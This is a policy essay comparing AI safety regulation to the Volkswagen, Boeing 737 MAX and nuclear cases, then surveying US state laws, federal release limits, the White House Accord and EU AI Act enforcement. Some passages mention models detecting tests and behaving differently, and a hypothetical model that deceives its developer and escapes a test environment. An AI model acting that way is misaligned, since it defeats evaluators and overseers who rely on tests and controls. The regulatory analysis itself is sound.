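A test that measures the right thing can still mislead if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015, whose software recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

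Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving a few cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested updated cars and still found too much pollution. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, and the scandal eventually cost it more than €30 billion.

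This plainly broke American law, which banned such software. Volkswagen's argument in Europe was closer to creative compliance. EU law also banned software that weakened pollution controls, except where it was needed to protect the engine from damage. Volkswagen's repair for some European cars still reduced exhaust cleaning when the temperature was below 15°C or above 33°C. The company relied on the exception, and the German authority had approved the repair. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exception could not cover software that would be active for most of the year in normal driving.

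AI developers face a version of this problem even when they are honest. Some models can detect a test and behave differently during it, though nobody designed them to. A developer could therefore publish accurate test results that give a false picture of how the model behaves in use.

The West Virginia method partly applies to AI models. Outsiders can study a model in ordinary use and check that the version on sale is the one the company tested. But the West Virginia researchers were measuring a known gas with a legal limit, and every drive produced some of it. A model's most dangerous behaviour may be so rare that thousands of ordinary conversations would not reveal it. Much of the relevant use also takes place inside the developer, where outsiders cannot observe it.

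### Boeing's 737 MAX

Crashes of two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on its behalf. American law had long allowed this. Manufacturers know their own designs best, and the agency would need a much larger staff to check everything itself. The employees were supposed to represent the FAA while working for a company that wanted its aircraft approved quickly. Congressional investigators later cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

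Boeing also had a reason to present the MAX as an update. It certified the aircraft as a variant of the 737, a design that the FAA first approved in 1967, and wanted pilots of the older version to switch without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful. In 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS in their dealings with the group responsible for training requirements. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, so the crew of the first aircraft to crash had no description of the system they were trying to counteract.

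China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the United States grounded it the day after that. The regulator closest to the manufacturer acted last, which suggests that closeness may have caused the delay but doesn't prove it. The US regulator, the FAA, said it was waiting for data that linked the two crashes. Several other regulators grounded the plane without waiting for the FAA to agree.

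American airlines had achieved an excellent safety record while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work, so delegation alone did not cause the disaster. Delegation became dangerous when the FAA no longer understood a critical system well enough to notice that it had changed. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

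The risk is probably greater in AI. The FAA had decades of settled engineering standards and could refuse to let an aircraft fly, yet it missed the change to MCAS. Governments that rely on AI developers' own tests usually have less expertise relative to the company than the FAA did, and fewer standards to compare the results with. They may also get less warning from past failures, because a model's contribution to a cyberattack or a fraud may be difficult to trace, whereas crash investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders.

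### Nuclear inspections after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran the country's reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and a bad grade embarrasses them in front of people they know.

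Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following years. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But every operator joined, leaving no comparison group, so nobody can separate the institute's effect from that of the new government rules after 1979.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a reactor, also backed the inspectors. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox recount that the institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked losing the income from its plant.

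Operators also had a financial stake in one another's conduct. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires them all to contribute if an accident at any reactor causes damage beyond that reactor's own insurance. The maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and is now more than $150 million. The industry's mutual insurer covered only members of the institute. Operators also had less to lose by cooperating than most companies do, because many were local monopolies with government-regulated prices and could help another plant improve without losing customers to it.

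Even this system had failures. In 2001, the commission's staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but they accepted a delay until the following February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had strongly influenced the decision to accept the delay. The peer inspectors had not caught the corrosion either.

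Like the nuclear industry, AI has few important companies, so their leaders could know one another's records and put pressure on the worst performer. AI companies also share some of the fear that nuclear companies felt after Three Mile Island, since a disaster at one developer could bring strict regulation of them all. But frontier developers compete directly for customers, and an inspector from a rival would see trade secrets that could be worth billions. They also have no common insurance pool that charges each of them for another's accident. Competition law can restrict how far companies may punish one another, which King and Lenox give as one reason the chemical industry's association had so little control over its members.

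Peer inspectors of AI would also know less about what to look for. Nuclear operators ran broadly similar reactors and could compare shutdowns, leaks and radiation doses across plants, but AI developers do not yet agree on how to measure many of the dangers that matter most. They could still usefully inspect one another's protection against theft of model weights or procedures for reporting incidents, where good practice is better established. The nuclear record offers much less support for relying on peers to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, particularly without a regulator that can stop the release.

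## The United States: state laws, voluntary pledges and control over releases

No US regulator has legal power over AI comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a reactor. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. California, New York and Illinois have, but their laws mostly govern what developers must write down, publish and report. These states can fine companies but cannot stop a release. Federal officials have relied on voluntary arrangements, though in June 2026 they reportedly restricted the release of two leading models without publishing any criteria, so outsiders had no rules to check the decisions against.

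### How SB 53 works

California's SB 53 covers a company once it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each averaging 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Later fine-tuning also counts towards the total. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* puts only a handful of models above the threshold in 2026, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

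The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

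A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its protection of model weights and its use of outside testers. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it also publishes a transparency report. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports.

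Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report, publishes a false statement or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that concealed an incident would break the law without risking that fine.

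### What SB 53 leaves to the company

California does not set the risk thresholds or approve the frameworks. A company must describe its approach to outside testing, but the act does not require it to hire outside testers. The company also decides what to redact to protect trade secrets or security, although it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The act does not allow the state to delay a release.

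The narrowest part of the law is its definition of an incident. Unless the harm is catastrophic, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment and copies a hospital's records, causing $20 million in damage but injuring nobody. The developer would have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could dispute each of those conditions. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked in September 2026 for advice on extending the duty to report to more "loss-of-control incidents".

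Courts must interpret the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which gives them some help with creative compliance. The act also excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds, but this excuse does not cover breaking the framework itself. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a developer that sincerely misread its own framework could escape liability for saying it had complied but still owe a fine for failing to comply.

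Ziosi and colleagues defend the light duties in SB 53. They argue that regulating too early could entrench bad policies and that waiting could leave the public exposed, so the law is meant to generate evidence for later rules. They accept that California needs to obtain enough information on serious incidents and strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation. Their case is reasonable, but it makes the law's narrow definition of an incident harder to defend, since near misses are some of the best evidence a government could collect.

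The public will learn even less than the state. Individual incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. This secrecy can protect a company whose systems are still vulnerable, but journalists and voters, who are supposed to make companies in democracies more trustworthy, will often be unable to tell which developer had a problem.

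CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that became law mirrored existing industry practice. SB 53 will therefore probably change the leading companies less than it changes a developer that had published nothing. But it can make weakening those practices more awkward for the leading companies, which now have to justify each material change in writing.

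### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and require similar frameworks. The table shows the main differences. New York's deadline and fines come from Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the Illinois entries come from the law firm Cooley (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
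|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Notable feature | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; a dedicated oversight office | Developers must publish a redacted audit report |

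New York's main advantage may be its office inside the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register, name a responsible contact and help fund the system. A regulator with its own staff and income is more likely to notice a breach than an emergency agency that handles AI as a side task, but New York's office will have no enforcement record until the act takes effect.

Illinois goes further on verification by requiring a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The auditor must have relevant expertise and avoid specified conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and to give the report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

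Auditors in Illinois will mainly check whether a company keeps its own promises. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as a way to confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". A developer with a vague framework could pass easily, much as chemical companies could earn Responsible Care certification without cutting pollution. The developer also chooses the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. But a careless audit should be more embarrassing if it is published than if it is kept private, and outsiders will be able to compare it with rival developers' reports.

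The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policy and practice. The law's supporters want the reports to do roughly that. Cooley also advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that protects confidential communications with lawyers. Privilege has proper uses, but a company could try to keep its most damaging findings from the state by routing them through its lawyers.

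During the debate over the New York bill, the trade association CCIA argued that mandatory audits would add inflexible costs without increasing safety. That objection is stronger if auditors check only paperwork than if they measure what a model can do. John Bailey takes a middle position in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three states. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

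The three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so they already work much like a national minimum. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House unanimously passed the bill. The timing suggests that state laws can change what companies publish even before the laws take effect, though OpenAI's legal framework is also the one that leaves more to the company's own judgment.

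### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI companies. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires developers to be audited. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise apply for a higher, state-approved status as independent verification organisations.

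Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These laws still allow companies to do that, but SB 813 gives them a reason to buy an audit voluntarily, because a court hearing a claim about harm from a model may treat the audit as relevant evidence. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both bills. The group objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

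Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports new deadlines of May 2027 for the criteria that verification organisations must meet and December 2027 for the register. In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on placing auditors inside frontier companies and requiring a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency.

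The resulting November recommendations would change the system far more than the September laws. The four-person panel included Gillian Hadfield, who had warned in 2024 that governments had too little information to assess frontier risks. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes proposals for mandatory independent testing, incident reports within 48 hours, and a state power to shut down a dangerous system if its developer refuses to act. The panel also suggested limiting the use of AI to design AI and requiring companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own research.

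Its most useful proposal may be that officials consider choosing the auditor for each evaluation, instead of letting companies choose. A similar arrangement reduced false reports in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told California's Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Having officials choose would reduce that pressure, and a licence that the state could revoke would give auditors another reason to be accurate.

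These proposals are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown powers. California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks in the same week as the recommendations, which suggests that the state is becoming more willing to confront developers.

### Federal policy before June 2026

The federal government once required some of this information itself, under a 2023 executive order from President Biden that told developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to remove AI policies that they considered barriers to innovation.

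In December 2025, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court if they were not "minimally burdensome". The order also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed to win in court, get Congress to pass a law or get the state to back down.

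States kept passing AI laws. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new ones by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Legislators also moved towards child safety and data centres, which the order had largely exempted. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed. Illinois still passed the strictest of the three frontier laws only months later.

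### The June order and the release limits

By June 2026, the administration had become more worried about the risks frontier models posed to computer security. Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main electronic intelligence agency, would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners.

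The scheme was voluntary on paper, and under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued later that month that the scheme had become such a requirement. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he says the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable over security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be available to only a small group of American companies, at the government's request.

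Ball's main complaint is that no company could know what it had to do to win approval. He thinks officials did not know either, because they had no safety standard for judging models. He expected them to refuse every request for general release until they had one. Companies would then have no rule to follow in letter or in spirit.

Delaying a model's release can cost a company far more than a fine because, as Ball explains, developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost at least 67 times California's maximum fine, so a federal request to delay has much more power to change a company's behaviour than SB 53 does. Companies may also find such a request hard to refuse if they want government contracts or official goodwill.

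Ball had a professional interest in the outcome because one of the affected models belonged to his employer, OpenAI, though he says the essay does not represent the company's views. He accepts that the security concerns are legitimate and blames officials and outside allies who had spent the previous year dismissing them. He also objects that developers need wide public use to improve their safeguards, and that restricting the best models to a few powerful organisations would itself be dangerous.

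The administration said it wanted to combine speed with security. The order describes overly burdensome regulation as a threat to American leadership, but says advanced AI creates new national security considerations that need coordinated action. Early access was meant to help defenders of hospitals, banks and public utilities find weaknesses before attackers did. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a short delay to give defenders time to fix them is easy to justify.

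Officials also have some reason to keep part of the test secret. McBarnet found in accounting that exact thresholds help companies get around a rule, and AI developers could similarly train a model to score just below a published limit. Officials could still publish the types of danger they test for, who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can appeal. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal was due to a dangerous result, a lack of staff or a political grudge.

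The lack of staff was a serious problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined GPT-5.3-Codex only months earlier and was an obvious candidate to develop criteria. But according to Ball, senior officials fired its new head, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of his appointment. Ball also cites reports that the rest of its staff spent much of the crisis under an order to stop work and could not communicate with other agencies. The June order does not mention the center and gives its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only a consulting role. The NSA has deep expertise in cyberattacks, but a cyber test run by an intelligence agency will provide little information about biological weapons or loss of control.

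### A private rulebook

The administration finished a framework in August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its contents from other reports and a person familiar with the White House briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but neither condition is clearly defined. Companies can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and officials from different bodies will review it.

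One reported provision would limit use of a model by the developer's employees during the review. That would reduce the risk from internal use only in the last weeks before release, since officials asked for models close to launch.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. This would exempt the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government appears to have approved them. Only a few companies attended the briefing, which adds to the concern that the largest developers are helping to write rules that their competitors cannot read.

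Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, said a public-safety rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The limits on general release were temporary for Astra, which OpenAI released to the public in September, but outsiders still could not look up the standard it had to meet.

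### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed a one-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls and audits, under which each company will:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack systems in unintended ways;
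- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

The structure is sensible because the outside auditor can catch problems that managers have missed or played down, and the findings can reach the board committee without going through executives who want to launch. If the companies carry it out properly, they will have independent checks more than a year before Illinois requires them.

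The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review notes that it provides no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also sets no standards for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, does not require companies to publish the results, and does not say what a board committee must do about a serious problem. The four layers do not include a promise to delay a release while the company fixes such a problem.

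A company could get a favorable audit for weak controls without breaking the accord's wording. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If its filter is intended to block half of all dangerous requests and does, the auditor could truthfully report success. To serve the accord's purpose, the auditor would also have to assess whether blocking half was enough.

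Because companies can keep the audits private, the public may struggle to tell whether the audits have been done. Useful signs would include the auditor's name, the scope of its access and the members of the board committee. Anthropic's delay to its next model and OpenAI's pauses in November were real precautions, but they do not show that either company has implemented the accord, because pausing is not one of its layers.

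### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

A voluntary promise can have legal force if a company uses it to mislead customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long applied Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, to companies that break their own published policies. In 2014, for example, it accused Snapchat of falsely promising users that their messages would disappear, although no law had required Snapchat to make that promise.

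The accord's wording could help the FTC bring a deception case. The signatories declared that their companies were committed to the four layers, and that these would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. If a company advertised that commitment but never hired an outside auditor, the commission would have a fairly simple case. It would have more trouble proving that an auditor was not independent enough, because the accord does not define independence. A company that made the promise sincerely and later dropped it openly would also be harder to accuse of deception.

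Even a successful case might not bring a fine at first. Snapchat paid nothing, but agreed to 20 years of outside privacy monitoring. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 FTC order. The commission would probably have to turn a company's promise into a binding order and then catch the company breaking that order before it could impose a large penalty.

The commission would also have to choose to bring a case. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and that December the commission cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the administration's AI policy. A president who signed the accord might want companies to honour it, but he could also discourage a case against a company he favours. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company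 that falsely claimed to have passed an audit under the accord could be liable there whatever the FTC did.

### Congress after the November elections

The accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and members of Congress already had several proposals. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), the draft would adopt the states' general approach nationally and override certain state laws on AI development for three years. In July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace oversight by security agencies with a civilian-led federal framework. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) described it as the strongest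 federal proposal so far, but as unlikely to pass Congress intact. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a separate framework in the autumn.

The hardest question for these bills is whether to override state law. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework must do so because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. This argument is strong for AI law in general, given over a hundred new state laws in half a year, but weaker for frontier safety, where the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the three states have created a coherent set of duties. Replacing those state laws with an equally strict federal law would simplify compliance, but overriding them without an equivalent would remove the only binding safety rules written specifically for frontier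 developers.

The November elections made a stricter federal law more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many races.

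Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. His position has shifted repeatedly. He said in early November that he did not mind guardrails, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Congress can investigate without the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to lead to hearings and subpoenas. Committees could demand the unpublished August framework, question officials about why they restricted Fable and GPT-5.6, and ask the accord's signatories for their audit reports. The administration could resist on national security grounds, but the companies would find it harder to justify having no audit.

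## The European Union: binding duties and a central enforcer

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is debating. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission acts through its AI Office, so a developer deals with one regulator for all 27 member countries. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with EU privacy law, which national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly. The Commission can also take a model off the market, which California, New York and Illinois cannot do under their frontier laws.

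### What providers must do

According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, every provider of such a model must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
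- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models might cause. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU threshold is a tenth of California's, and the cluster of 100,000 chips in the California example would reach the EU threshold in about three days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so a company that stays just under it may still face the rules.

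Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the last two.

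Under SB 53, a company that writes a vaguer plan has a lighter duty. The AI Act requires the company to reduce the risk, so a company that followed a vague plan perfectly could still break the law if the plan did too little. This brings the letter of the law closer to its purpose, but the Act does not give a number for how much reduction is enough, so somebody still has to decide.

The law firm WSGR notes that providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before 2 August 2025. A company therefore has a reason to present a new release as a version of an old model. The Commission's guidelines might help it do so, because they treat later development as part of the same model's lifecycle.

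### From information requests to fines

The Commission's powers range from asking for documents to recalling a model and fining its provider.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand the provider's documents and further information | The information is necessary for checking compliance |
| Evaluation | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
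| Corrective measures | Tell the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | For a systemic risk, an evaluation has already raised serious concern |
| Withdrawal | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

A provider must answer an information request under Article 91 of the Act. The Commission can fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer without having to prove that its model is dangerous.

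If the answers are not enough, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows testers as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. This should make it harder for a developer to learn the test questions and train the model to pass, though the model might still recognise the test on its own.

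The Commission chooses any outside experts and must consider their business ties with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an appointment but cannot appoint experts itself. The reforms that made factory audits in Gujarat more honest also took the choice of auditor away from the factory.

The Commission's power to order corrective measures is uneven. *Article 93* lets the Commission request compliance with the general duties in Article 53, but it does not mention the extra duties for systemic risk in Article 55. The Commission can request steps to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If officials find a company's risk assessment far too thin, they may have to test the model before they can ask for better safeguards, though they could still seek a fine for the breach.

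A provider can also offer to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make that offer binding and close the matter without a deception case, which the US Federal Trade Commission would probably need.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it has preliminary grounds for finding a breach. This may worry companies more than a fine because they would lose sales, although only in Europe.

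Under *Article 101*, negligence is enough for a fine, so a company that carelessly misreads its duties can be fined even if it was sincere. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

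### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, and the Code of Practice spells out one way to meet them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed untested rules for the models behind AI products and suggested that companies regulate themselves through codes. As a compromise, the final Act made the duties binding but left much of the detail to a voluntary code.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, who drafted the code without pay. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. The experts published three drafts for comment before the final version appeared in July 2025, more than two months late. AI developers had their own workshops with the drafters. Other participants shared large online meetings where few could speak, though they could ask for separate conversations.

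It made sense to give developers this access, since they know the technology best and only they can sign the code. It also gave them leverage, because a code that no leading developer signed would have been nearly useless. But the drafters did not need the companies to agree to any particular rule, and they kept some that companies disliked. In February 2025, Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, called the draft's requirements unworkable and technically unfeasible, according to Portfolio's *Indul a nagy brüsszeli AI-hadjárat* (2025).

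The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which contains the commitments on safety frameworks and reassessing changed models, applies only to models with systemic risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that providers must test models in ways that draw out what they can do in practice and take safety measures in proportion to the risks they find.

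### Who signed, and what signing changes

Twenty-six companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

Meta still has to obey the AI Act. A company that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information. It also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

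The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge points out that signing does not create even a legal presumption of compliance. Under Article 53, only companies that meet a formal European standard get that presumption, and no such standard yet exists for these models. The Commission can therefore examine a signatory's conduct and find that the company broke the Act.

This is the code's best protection against creative compliance. Under the code, measures should also be interpreted according to their purpose, so a company that used a clever reading to defeat that purpose would be going against both the code and the broader duty in the Act.

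But companies still write much of their own standard, because under the safety chapter each one writes its own framework, and OpenAI's gives the company a lot of discretion. The code brings companies closer to following the spirit of the rules only if the AI Office is willing to reject a company's judgment.

Outsiders will have trouble telling whether it does, because companies give their full frameworks to the AI Office in confidence. For example, the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework from Mistral by June 2026. If any of Mistral's models poses a systemic risk, the company should have given the AI Office a framework, but the public cannot check whether it did.

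### Dialogue first

The AI Office prefers to talk with providers before it uses its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's "first tool of choice". The office held these dialogues throughout the year before enforcement began and planned to continue or intensify them afterwards.

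This approach suits rules that depend on technical judgment. An official who can question a company's engineers may learn more about whether a test is any good than one who exchanges letters with its lawyers. But talks can become a way to postpone a decision. They also take place in private, so the public cannot tell whether a company improved its safeguards under pressure or talked its way out of doing so.

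Companies can also decline to take part. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

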